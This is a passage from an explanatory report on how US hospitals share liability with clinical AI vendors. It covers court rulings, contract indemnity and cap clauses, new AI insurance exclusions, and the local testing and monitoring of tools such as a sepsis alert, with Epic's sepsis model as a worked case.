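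| Claim | Result on appeal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked the judge to rule on it |
| Negligence by HeartWise | Rejected | Interpreting results and diagnosing patients were the clinic's job |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that its website helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Fraud by the clinic | Rejected | He had already come for his appointment when he saw the brochures |

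The Alabama Supreme Court's decision is too narrow to prove that a clause leaving the final decision to the clinician protects a vendor from negligence claims. The court said HeartWise would have been responsible for entering the data wrongly or using inaccurate criteria in the software, but the widow alleged neither, and her experts did not criticise the software's design. Her cardiologist blamed the clinic for using a program built for people in their fifties on a man of 29. The court also held that her complaint was really about medical care, and she had conceded that Alabama's malpractice statute did not cover HeartWise.

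The clause therefore helped show who did which job. If the woman with the brain bleed alleges that poor training data left the CT program unable to detect small bleeds, her claim concerns the developer's own work. A clause that leaves the reading of scans to the radiologist would not rebut that claim, but it would still help the developer argue that the radiologist's mistake was the real cause of her injury.

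Hogan Lovells cites the negligence ruling to show how a contract can be useful, and advises companies to market AI tools as adding to medical judgement, not replacing it. Its short account leaves out the fraud ruling, which is a good reason to take that advice. The widow alleged that HeartWise had promised to take the guesswork out of a patient's health and to detect heart attacks. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false, because HeartWise had not raised that point in the trial court. One justice would have dismissed the fraud claim for lack of evidence that Sampson relied on the advertising. Even so, a vendor that tells the public its tool finds hidden disease will have trouble arguing from its licence that the tool only assists doctors.

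A hospital that signs such a clause confirms in writing that its own staff interpret the output. A hospital could also face the cardiologist's criticism, since it decides which patients a tool screens.

### Government action over accuracy claims

Governments can act against a developer without proving that anyone was hurt. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised that its rate of "severe hallucinations", or serious invented statements, was less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. For five years it must explain how it calculates any such figure and tell customers about known risks of its products.

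If the example hospital's staff read 500 AI summaries a day, or 182,500 a year, they would see fewer than two severe errors a year at the advertised rate and about 180 if the true rate were one in 1,000. By checking 3,000 summaries, the hospital would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one severe error at the higher rate. Confirming the advertised rate would take checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. A buyer can therefore detect a gross exaggeration but cannot realistically verify a claim like this one.

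Vendors face greater financial risk when their false statements lead the government to pay. In 2017 the health-record vendor eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle allegations that it had concealed its software's failure to meet federal certification requirements. According to the Justice Department, the company had programmed in only the drug codes used in the certification test. Claims based on false certification will reach fewer AI tools after December 28, 2026, when certification stops requiring vendors to disclose how their predictive models work.

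Later cases have mostly concerned consumer products. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised 98% accuracy for a program that detects AI-written text, a figure the commission put at 53% for general text. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the claims echo earlier ones against Meta. No government appears to have brought another case like *Pieces* over the accuracy of a tool sold to hospitals. Such settlements can improve what vendors tell buyers, but the Texas settlement paid nothing to patients or hospitals.

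### How far the claims shift to the hospital

No rule prevents the woman with the brain bleed from suing the developer. The main difficulty is proof. Her claim against the radiologist depends mostly on another radiologist's testimony, but a claim against the developer also requires engineers and access to the model and its test data. The appeal ruling in *Sampson* came more than seven years after the death, and the one in *Lowe* came more than six years after the injury. Neither case had gone to trial by then. A family that needs money for care will often settle with the hospital first, as the family in *Lowe* did.

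Some changes would make it easier to sue developers. An appeals court could hold that clinical software is a product, or legislators could pass one of the proposed liability statutes. Better access to test results would let patients name a specific flaw. Tools that work without a clinician would weaken the defence that a doctor made the decision. The developer of IDx-DR, a program that diagnoses diabetic eye disease, already accepts liability for injuries the system causes, according to the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*.

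The obstacles a patient faces in suing the developer also affect a hospital that has paid her and wants the developer to share the cost. In most states, a defendant can claim *contribution* only from someone who was also liable to the patient. If preemption protects the developer, or nobody can prove a defect, the hospital's contribution claim usually fails too. Some states let the jury assign part of the fault to a developer that is not in the lawsuit, but the hospital then has to prove the defect. A contractual indemnity can avoid these obstacles, because the developer can promise to pay whether or not the patient could have sued it.

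## Negotiating the contract and the insurance

The vendor usually writes the first draft of the contract, and usually writes it to protect itself. A hospital that wants an indemnity has to ask for one. It also has to read the surrounding clauses, because some can reduce the indemnity to almost nothing and others make the hospital indemnify the vendor.

### The clauses that decide who pays

Hospitals and vendors rarely publish their contracts, so *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* offers no specific advice on indemnity clauses for scribes. PointClickCare, which sells health record software mainly to nursing homes, does publish its terms online. Its *Addendum to MSA* (2026) covers an ambient scribe that another company, Nabla, supplies, and customers must also accept Nabla's licence.

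A *warranty* is a promise about the product, and a buyer can claim compensation if the promise proves false. In certain sales, the law implies some warranties, such as fitness for ordinary use, unless the contract excludes them. PointClickCare provides the scribe "as is" and excludes every warranty it legally can. Nabla promises only that the software will substantially match its documentation for the first 30 days. Most AI vendors exclude any warranty that the output is accurate, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist*.

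Most contracts also contain an "entire agreement" clause. ONC's *EHR Contracts* (2013), a federal guide for buyers of health record systems, warns that this clause can make a vendor's sales promises unenforceable. If the CT vendor promises in its brochure to catch 95% of bleeds, the hospital needs that figure in the contract.

Other clauses leave the final decision to the clinician. PointClickCare makes its customers responsible for finding and correcting the scribe's errors before they rely on a note. Such a clause doesn't by itself shift the cost of a claim, but it helps a vendor argue for a smaller share of the fault, as a similar one helped the developer in *Sampson v. HeartWise*. Makers of general-purpose chatbots go further. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* notes that OpenAI's terms put any use of its outputs at the user's "sole risk". This matters to a hospital whose doctors build their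 own tools on a chatbot. Some scribe vendors disclaim use in "high-risk contexts". *Regulating the drafting fiction* reports that guidance in Ontario advises health organisations to be cautious about that wording, since healthcare is usually high risk.

A *limitation of liability* usually caps the total the vendor can owe and excludes whole categories of loss. Nabla caps its liability at three months' fees and excludes damages for personal injury. Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care* puts the common cap for online software at 12 months' fees, and suggests a higher cap for tools that support clinical decisions than for those that write notes. If an AI scribe costs the hospital $40,000 a month, a three-month cap is $120,000 and a 12-month cap is $480,000. Healthcare Law Insights (2026) adds that standard caps and exclusions can leave a health organisation unable to recover regulatory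 fines or the cost of notifying patients after a breach.

Nabla indemnifies its customers only against claims that its software infringes someone's patent, copyright or trade secret. For claims by injured patients, the customer indemnifies the vendor. PointClickCare's customers must cover its losses from claims over a death or injury that arises from using the scribe, from its output, or from staff failing to correct its errors. They must also cover claims that arise from not using the scribe. ONC reported in 2013 that standard health record contracts often required customers to indemnify the vendor even if its software had caused the injury. Courts in many states will make a customer pay for the vendor's own negligence only if the clause clearly requires it, so a hospital can argue that a vague clause doesn't cover that negligence.

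### What a $4 million settlement costs the hospital

Suppose a patient at the example hospital suffers permanent harm from sepsis. A software fault stopped the alert from firing, and the nurses had skipped two rounds of checks. The patient sues in a state that lets a patient collect the whole sum from any defendant at fault. The hospital settles the claims against both itself and the vendor for $4 million, because many states let a settling defendant seek contribution from another party only if the settlement also ended that party's liability. An arbitrator then assigns 70% of the fault to the hospital and 30% to the vendor, whose share of the settlement is $1.2 million.

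| What the contract provides | Vendor pays | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|
| A $250,000 cap on whatever the vendor owes | $250,000 | $3.75 million |
| An uncapped indemnity for the vendor's share | $1.2 million | $2.8 million |
| The hospital must indemnify the vendor | Nothing | $4 million, plus the vendor's defence costs |

Without any of these clauses, the hospital would have only a contribution claim for the $1.2 million.

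The second row depends on the contract's details. A general cap also limits an indemnity unless the contract exempts it, so a hospital with both clauses would collect $250,000. Some indemnities cover only sums "finally awarded" against the hospital. ONC points out that this excludes settlements, so the hospital in the example would get nothing. If the contract requires the hospital to notify the vendor promptly of a claim and let the vendor control the defence, the hospital can also lose its indemnity by failing to do either. Handing over control is awkward in a malpractice case, because the vendor's best defence may be to blame the hospital's nurses.

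In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient can collect $2.8 million from the hospital and has to pursue the vendor for the other $1.2 million. The cap then costs the hospital nothing, because the vendor owes that money to the patient, who never agreed to a cap. An indemnity for the vendor's share is also worth much less. But if the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor, the vendor can pass on its $1.2 million and its legal costs, and the hospital again bears the full $4 million. In these states a hospital should concentrate on removing its indemnity of the vendor. Some states mix the two rules. In Texas, for example, a defendant that is more than 50% at fault can owe the whole sum, so the figures in the table would apply to a hospital with 70% of the fault.

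Mello and Guha suggest dividing the indemnity by cause, so that the developer pays for errors in the model's output and the hospital pays for poor deployment or misuse. This follows a principle in ONC's guide that the party with more control over a risk should carry more of it, and the American Medical Association takes a similar view. The cause is sometimes disputed, however. If a laboratory changes its units and the alert processes the results incorrectly, the vendor will call it a deployment error and the hospital will reply that the software should have rejected impossible values. The contract can settle such cases by listing which data checks each side must run.

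### How common these terms are

The best figures cover AI contracts in general rather than healthcare contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts, to compare a sample of AI vendors' contracts with contracts for online software.

| Term | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
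| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claims rights over customers' data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Only 33% of the AI vendors indemnified customers against intellectual property claims. TermScout holds thousands of agreements, but Mack does not give the number of AI contracts in the sample, the size of the caps, or how many vendors indemnify customers for physical injuries. If the sample held only 50 AI contracts, chance could explain the small difference in vendors' caps but could not easily explain the 25-point gap in documentation warranties.

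ONC's guide gives no percentages and draws on the experience of its author, a lawyer who had negotiated for healthcare providers for many years. The guide is 13 years old, but the clause it warned about most is still in use, for example in PointClickCare's terms.

Online terms may also be harsher than those a large hospital signs. Abridge caps its liability to clinicians who sign up on its website at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, and gives them one year to bring a claim, though patients often sue later than that. Health systems sign separate master agreements with Abridge, but the online terms provide that they still govern each clinician's account "notwithstanding any master agreement". A doctor who accepts the online terms could therefore give Abridge an argument against the terms the hospital negotiated. Mello recommends in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI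 Tools* that hospitals bargain for a clause making such disclaimers inapplicable.

### Information and withdrawal rights

With the federal model card rule ending on December 28, 2026, a hospital can attach the last published card to its contract, have the vendor warrant that it is accurate, and require a new one with each update. It can ask the CT and scribe vendors for the same information. The contract should cover:

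- *Training data*: which patients, hospitals and years the data came from, and whether race, sex, age or disability is an input. The hospital needs the second part for its duties under section 92.210.
- *Validation results*: how accurate the tool was, for which groups, and how many patients each group contained. Mello also suggests asking what the tool did badly in testing and whether the hospital can talk to similar customers.
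- *Updates*: notice before each change, a description of it, and new test results.
- *Logs*: the inputs, output, time and software version for each patient, kept until patients can no longer sue. That can take many years for a newborn. PointClickCare states that it keeps no audit logs of customers' use of its scribe.
- *Help in litigation*: a stored copy of each old version, so that an expert can rerun the patient's case, and access to engineers who can explain it. National Law Review adds that the vendor should support the hospital in regulatory proceedings.
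- *Withdrawal*: the right to pause the tool, return to an earlier version, or end the contract without penalty if the tool becomes unsafe.

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends many of the same rights and notes that they do not require unrestricted access to the source code. That should answer a vendor's objection that granting them would reveal its trade secrets.

The online terms of Abridge and PointClickCare both restrict customers from disclosing test results. A hospital that found its AI scribe leaving out drug allergies might need the vendor's permission to show the results to a neighbouring hospital. The hospital should ask for an exception that lets it share test results and screenshots with other customers, regulators and patient safety organisations.

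The contract can also state how well the tool must perform. Vendors resist this because AI output is probabilistic and, as Thompson Coburn's *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations* notes, depends heavily on the customer's data and set-up. They have a point, because a good tool can miss a short-term target by chance. Suppose the CT vendor promises to catch at least 90% of bleeds in every quarter, and the hospital sees 25 bleeds a quarter. A program that catches 95% of bleeds on average would still fail that test about one quarter in eight. Measured over a year and 100 bleeds, it would fail about 1% of the time. An annual test is therefore fairer to the vendor, though the hospital should keep the right to switch the tool off sooner. Mack suggests remedies such as retraining the model or crediting fees.

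A warranty can also cover bias. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* describes contracts in which the vendor promises that it has validated the model on diverse data and audits it regularly, and must indemnify the hospital if it has not done so.

### What a small hospital can get

Mello and Guha wrote in 2024 that hospitals were in a buyer's market. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) explains that many vendors want patient data as well as sales, which puts hospitals "in a great position to bargain". This applies most to a large academic system with millions of records. A hospital with 25 beds has little data to offer and pays small fees. The example hospital, with 400 beds, is in between. It has less bargaining power with its record vendor than with its other two vendors, because it can hardly replace its record system over one alert.

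Some vendors do not negotiate their contracts, and others lack the authority to change the terms. For example, PointClickCare's customers must accept Nabla's licence, which PointClickCare has no authority to change. Medical Economics (2026) reports that many medical practices sign AI contracts without knowing what happens if the tool contributes to an error.

A small hospital can buy jointly with its neighbours or through a purchasing group, so that the vendor risks losing many customers at once. It can also ask first for terms the vendor can easily grant, such as notice of updates, access to logs and a right to leave. When a vendor refuses to indemnify a customer for biased or inaccurate output, National Law Review suggests using that refusal as leverage to get help with detecting those errors. If the hospital can win only one point about money, it should probably be the removal of its own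 promise to indemnify the vendor. That promise can cost the hospital money in every state, and removing it doesn't make the vendor responsible for anyone else's fault.

Offering patient data in exchange for better terms is riskier because HIPAA limits its sale. If the vendor won't change its terms, the hospital can either decline to buy or knowingly accept the risk. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* advises recording the unresolved risks and the reasons for the decision. The record can show that the hospital took care, but it also proves what the hospital knew, so someone has to follow up on the listed risks.

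### What the hospital's own insurance covers

*Malpractice insurance* pays claims that careless treatment injured a patient, and would be the main policy in the sepsis case. *General liability insurance* covers other injuries, such as a visitor's fall, and some privacy claims. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) calls it the bedrock for bodily injury claims. That is true for most businesses, but hospitals' general liability policies usually exclude professional care. *Cyber insurance* pays for investigating a data breach, notifying patients and, in some policies, regulatory fines. It seldom covers physical injury.

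Cyber insurance may also not cover a leak if employees send the data out themselves. Risk Management Magazine reports that insurers refuse coverage when staff paste confidential data into AI tools their employer has not approved, treating this as gross negligence or a failure to maintain promised security controls.

A promise to indemnify the vendor can create a debt that no policy covers. In the first kind of state in the example, the hospital would owe the patient $4 million with or without a contract, so its malpractice insurer should pay up to the policy limit. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the hospital owes the vendor's $1.2 million share only because it promised to pay it, and liability policies commonly exclude debts that arise only from a contract. ONC advised buyers to ask their broker about this before signing, since coverage can depend on the indemnity's exact wording.

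### The new AI exclusions

Until recently most policies did not mention AI, and insurers paid for AI-related losses like any others. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and officers, professional errors, and the management of benefit plans. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most general liability insurers build on, published optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes three of them.

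| Form | What it excludes | Where it could matter to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", under general liability | The hospital's or the vendor's general policy |
| CG 40 48 | Only "personal and advertising injury", which includes some privacy claims | Lawsuits over recorded visits |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work | A scribe vendor whose software contributed to a patient's injury |

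ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system, or a model trained on data, that can create "content or responses", including text, images and audio. The scribe clearly fits. The sepsis alert and the CT program produce a score or a flag. Most people would not call them generative, but an insurer could argue that a flag is a "response".

These forms do not apply to malpractice policies. Covington's *AI Brings New Insurance Concerns for Healthcare Providers* (2023) reported that insurers had not yet revised malpractice policies for AI and said the policies might still cover AI mistakes that resemble human ones. That analysis is now three years old. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, expects insurers to add some version of an AI exclusion to most kinds of policy. Fenwick, a law firm, warns that insurers may also narrow cover quietly by changing definitions,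 so searching a renewal for the word "exclusion" is not enough.

An exclusion for any claim "arising out of" AI could remove much of a malpractice policy's coverage. Suppose the AI scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a note, the doctor signs the note, and another doctor prescribes penicillin. Malpractice insurance has traditionally covered both doctors' mistakes, but the insurer could refuse to pay because the scribe wrote the note. In a hospital that uses the scribe at most visits, insurers could make that argument in a large share of claims. Nick Studer of the insurance broker Marsh argues that AI will often be "impossible to unbundle" from the other causes of a loss (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

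Marsh earns its money by arranging cover, so it has reason to dislike exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. In July 2026 Lam did not know how many insurers were using the forms, and Marsh reported very few AI claims in October. Courts have not yet issued a leading ruling on how to interpret the exclusions. United Policyholders' *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* notes that courts read exclusions narrowly and may not enforce one that would defeat the purpose of the policy. The hospital with the penicillin case would have a good argument, but it might have to pay the patient first and then sue its insurer. It is much cheaper to ask the insurer before renewal to confirm in writing that the policy covers care in which clinicians used AI.

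### What a vendor's indemnity is worth

A vendor can pay an indemnity only from its own assets and its insurance. Many AI vendors are young companies with few assets, and their insurance may not cover patient injuries. Software companies usually buy cover for technology errors, which often excludes bodily injury, and a scribe vendor whose products policy includes CG 35 08 has no cover for it there either. Insurance Business' *AI creates new insurance risks for digital health firms* describes a report in which the insurer Beazley warns that one patient injury can lead to claims under malpractice, cyber, technology and general liability policies at once. According to the report, the share of digital health firms that buy a single combined policy rose from 40% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. Beazley sells combined policies, but they do leave fewer gaps between insurers.

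One software fault can also injure patients at many hospitals. Suppose a faulty update to the sepsis alert harms ten patients, and the vendor owes $1.2 million in each case under uncapped indemnities, or $12 million in total. If the vendor's only money is an insurance policy with a $5 million limit, split equally across the cases, the hospital in each case receives $500,000. The example hospital then bears $3.5 million of its $4 million settlement, compared with $2.8 million if the vendor could pay in full.

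A hospital should require the vendor to carry a minimum amount of insurance, as Mello and Guha recommend, and check that the policy covers bodily injury caused by the vendor's AI. It should also ask whether all the vendor's customers share one limit. Many of these policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so the vendor should have to keep its cover for several years after the contract ends. The vendor's parent company or a large investor may be willing to guarantee the indemnity. Vendors usually offer a one-page certificate as proof of insurance, but it may not list the exclusions, so the hospital should ask for the policy itself.

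## Testing the tool, monitoring it and reporting harm

An indemnity and the vendor's insurance pay for part of a loss after an injury, but testing may let the hospital find a fault before it injures a patient. If an injury happens anyway, the test records are the hospital's main evidence that it took care. The hospital lists the tool, rates its risk, tests it on its own patients' records, and runs it silently, with the output hidden from clinicians. It then decides whether to switch the tool on, monitors it, and withdraws it if it fails.

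### Which testing rules are binding

No federal rule specifically requires a hospital to test AI before using it. The closest binding rule is Medicare's condition on quality programs, 42 CFR 482.21, which CMS's *Revision to State Operations Manual (SOM), Hospital Appendix A* (2023) reprints with instructions for surveyors, who inspect hospitals for Medicare. A hospital must run a "hospital-wide, data-driven" program to measure and improve its care, including care provided under contract. It must give priority to high-risk, high-volume or problem-prone areas, track medical errors, analyse their causes and act on them. The governing body must decide how often the hospital collects data and in how much detail.

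CMS lets each hospital choose its own measures, so a hospital could in principle comply without collecting any figures on its sepsis alert. That choice becomes harder to defend once the alert has failed. The instructions give "alarms not working properly" as an example of equipment failure and count a near miss as an error, so an alert that stopped firing for a week would belong in the error system even if nurses caught every case of sepsis. Surveyors pick at least three errors or adverse events and ask for written evidence that the hospital looked for the cause, changed something and checked that the change lasted.

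In one of CMS's examples, a hospital's quality records show three wrong-site operations in a year and five near misses, and nobody acted on them. Surveyors should rarely use a hospital's own quality data against it, but here the data show that the quality program is not working. A hospital that records the cases its AI sepsis alert misses and does nothing about them is in much the same position.

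Most hospitals meet Medicare's requirements through accreditation by a private body, usually the Joint Commission, rather than routine state inspections. In September 2025 the commission published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). The guidance is voluntary and recommends a named leader for AI, regular reports to the board, local testing, monitoring, bias checks, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events.

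In June 2026 CHAI released playbooks for putting the guidance into practice, and the commission launched a certification based on them. Any healthcare organisation can apply, but Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes that the program does not certify individual products. A certified hospital can therefore still use a sepsis alert that performs poorly. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey announced in July that it was the first health network to earn the certification.

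National Law Review expects the guidance to influence future accreditation. A CMS rule of June 12, 2026 may slow that down, because it requires accreditors to match their baseline standards to Medicare's conditions, according to the American Hospital Association. Those conditions do not mention AI, so accreditors may have to keep any AI requirements outside the baseline.

| Source | Binding? | What it means for a purchased tool |
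|---|---|---|
| 42 CFR 482.21 | Yes, for hospitals in Medicare | Track errors, find causes, act, and include contracted services |
| CMS's instructions to surveyors | They direct surveyors and explain the rule, but add no duties of their own | A preview of what an inspector will ask to see |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | Yes, for hospitals that take federal money | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination risk |
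| 21 CFR Part 803 | Yes, if the tool is a medical device | Report deaths and serious injuries |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance and playbooks | No | A model for testing and monitoring |
| Joint Commission certification | No | Outside review of the hospital's management of AI |

In a negligence case, a patient's lawyer can still use the voluntary documents as evidence of feasible care, as with the accreditation standards in *Darling*. Critical access hospitals, Medicare's term for the smallest rural hospitals, have a parallel quality condition, according to eCFR.

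The Medicare rules may change. On November 10, CMS proposed changes to its requirements for 21 types of provider, according to Cedar News' *CMS Proposes Rolling Back Hospital and Nursing Home Requirements* (2026). The current conditions apply until CMS issues a final rule. CMS has also revised the surveyors' manual in *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026), mainly to cover psychiatric hospitals.

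### Listing the tools and rating their risk

The example hospital already needs a register of tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits. It can extend that register to every AI tool and list each one's owner, software version, alert threshold, FDA status and date of the last test. Purchasing records alone will miss some tools, because an electronic health record vendor can add an AI feature in a routine update. The hospital therefore has to compare the register with the software it is running.

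An accreditor would look for a named person responsible for each tool on the hospital's list of AI tools, and a surveyor may ask whether the quality program covers every department. In court, a tool's absence from the list suggests that nobody was responsible for it.

The hospital then decides how much testing each tool needs. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI suggest asking how close the tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong if it performs poorly. Mello also considers how likely errors are, whether anyone has time to catch them, and how severe the harm would be. By these criteria, the sepsis alert carries the most risk, because a missed case can be fatal and nobody sees an alert that did not fire. The CT program is safer only if radiologists read unflagged scans promptly and fully. A doctor can correct the scribe's draft before signing it, but the hospital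 produces thousands of drafts a week.

Mello's rating also includes legal factors, such as whether federal law would block a claim against the developer. Those factors matter for the contract and the insurance, but they are a poor guide to how much testing to do, because a patient's ability to sue the developer does not affect how safe the tool is. A court would look at the date of the rating, the reasons for it, and whether the hospital's effort matched it. If the hospital rated the alert high risk and then never checked it, the rating would help the patient's case.

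### Testing on the hospital's own patients

*Local validation* means testing a purchased tool on the hospital's own patients before relying on it. For the sepsis alert, the hospital first runs the model on stored records. Before anyone sees the results, the hospital writes down which patients to include, how it will decide who had sepsis, and which threshold it will test. Otherwise staff may unintentionally choose the definition that makes the tool look best.

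Testing a tool on stored records can make it look better than it is. A laboratory result may be recorded under the time the nurse drew the blood, even though the ward received it two hours later, so the model gets the result earlier in the test than it would at the bedside. A *silent trial* avoids this by running the tool on live data and saving its scores without showing them to staff, who continue to screen patients as before.

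The silent trial carries a small legal risk, because a patient might deteriorate while the hospital's computers hold a high score that nobody has seen. The hospital can reduce that risk by recording why it is hiding the scores, who approved the trial, and that patients still receive the usual screening. To test the CT program, staff can compare its hidden flags with radiologists' final reports. The scribe needs a small pilot in which doctors check its drafts against recordings made with patients' consent.

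In this hypothetical example, the hospital tests the sepsis alert on 2,000 patients without showing the alerts to clinicians. That takes about five weeks if the hospital admits 20,000 people a year.

| | Vendor's figures | Hospital's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 140 (7%) | 100 (5%) |
| Sepsis patients the alert caught | 112 (80%) | 60 (60%) |
| Sepsis patients it missed | 28 | 40 |
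| False alerts | 186 (10% of the other 1,860) | 285 (15% of the other 1,900) |
| Share of alerts that were right | 38% | 17% |

The hospital now knows that the alert misses two in five patients with sepsis, compared with one in five in the vendor's figures. Nurses will also answer almost six alerts for every correct one, when they might have expected fewer than three. Only part of this difference comes from having fewer septic patients. If the alert had caught 80% of septic patients and raised false alarms for 10% of the others, as the vendor reported, it would have produced 80 true and 190 false alerts here, and 30% would have been correct. The drop from 30% to the actual 17% reflects worse performance on these patients.

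An alert with a true detection rate of 80% would almost never catch 60 or fewer of 100 septic patients by chance. A trial of 200 patients, 10 of them with sepsis, would give the hospital much weaker evidence, because the same alert would catch six or fewer of those 10 about one time in eight.

The vendor's results may differ from the trial's because the vendor defined sepsis differently or tested on patients with clearer symptoms, or because the hospital is sending the model incomplete data. The trial therefore does not prove that the vendor lied. The hospital should check its data feeds first, then ask the vendor to explain the gap.

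The hospital should also count how often staff learned something new from the alert. If doctors had already ordered antibiotics or cultures for 35 of the 60 detected patients, the alert could have helped at most 25, or one for every 14 alerts. Lowering the threshold might catch 75 of the 100 patients, but if the false alarm rate rose to 30%, there would be 570 false alarms and only 12% of alerts would be right.

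### Why an ignored test is dangerous in court

Before the trial of the alert, a patient suing for corporate negligence would have had to prove that the hospital should have known the alert performed poorly. The trial report now proves that the hospital knew. If the hospital switches the alert on unchanged, tells nurses that it catches 80% of cases and drops its old screening, the lawyer for a patient the alert missed can show the jury the report. The vendor can use the same report to argue that the hospital accepted the risk and should bear most of the cost.

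Skipping the test would not be safer. The hospital would still have to explain why it never checked, and it would have given up its best chance of preventing the injury. A hospital that tested the tool, found 60%, kept its old screening and told nurses the true figure has a good answer to a claim that it was careless.

Some of this evidence may stay out of court. Many states protect hospitals' internal reviews of care, and federal law protects material that a hospital prepares for a *patient safety organisation*, a federally listed body that collects confidential reports of errors. Ordinary records of how the hospital runs its equipment are often not protected. If a hospital withholds protected records and cannot show compliance some other way, CMS, which runs Medicare, instructs its surveyors to cite a deficiency. The hospital therefore needs at least one plain report of the results and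 what it decided to do that it is willing to show.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known local test found a gap similar to the one in the example. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

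The researchers measured Epic's model by its *area under the curve*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, far below the figures Epic had reported. At the threshold the researchers tested, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

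Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that doctors and nurses should use a higher threshold to reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would have done so, but it would also have missed more cases. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not mistaken, but thought its reliance on billing codes was of little use to clinicians. A vendor's figure can therefore be correct but give a ward little of the information it needs.

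Later tests found that the Epic sepsis model's performance varied between hospitals. In a study of nine hospitals, it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Outside tests of the first version produced scores from 0.47, worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

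Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version beat the old one at all four and scored between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's figures or better. So local testing can also support a vendor's claims. All four systems had tuned the model first, so the study does not show how it performs without tuning, and it did not measure whether fewer patients died.

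Even with those scores, when the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The example hospital's 17% is within that range and does not by itself make an alert worthless. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many more patients with sepsis than it expected.

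The new version also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, this affected 30% of sepsis cases, so a hospital needs another way to screen new arrivals.

Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. A hospital still using the original would struggle to persuade a court that nobody could have known of the model's problems. It needs either its own evidence that the model works on its patients or a record of why it has not switched.

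### Deciding to go live, monitoring and withdrawing

The people who decide whether to switch a tool on should see the test results and sign a dated decision, because a patient's lawyer will ask who had the authority to refuse it. The decision should state the alert threshold, who receives the alert, which existing checks stay in place, when the hospital will test again, and what staff will learn about the tool's errors.

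Mello presents a hypothetical case that shows why the existing checks matter. A hospital's sepsis tool replaces the screening that nurses did at the start of each shift. The tool does not alert for a patient whose illnesses and recent surgery gave him unusual vital signs, and he dies. Mello asks whether the hospital should have told nurses to use the tool only as a supplement, and what it had told them about the tool's performance. The tool missed 40 cases in the example hospital's own trial, so that hospital could hardly justify dropping the old screening.

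After launch, the simplest check is to count the alerts each day. At the rate in the trial, the hospital would see about nine or ten a day, and a day with none would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 days. If an update or a changed laboratory feed stops the alerts, someone could notice the next morning.

The hospital has to compare alerts with patients' diagnoses, perhaps monthly at first, because the number of alerts does not show whether they are right. It also has to check the results separately for women, older patients and other groups. With about 80 sepsis cases a month, a fall in the share detected from 60% to 45% would probably show up within a month or two. The hospital should also test the tool again when the vendor updates the model or when it changes its own equipment.

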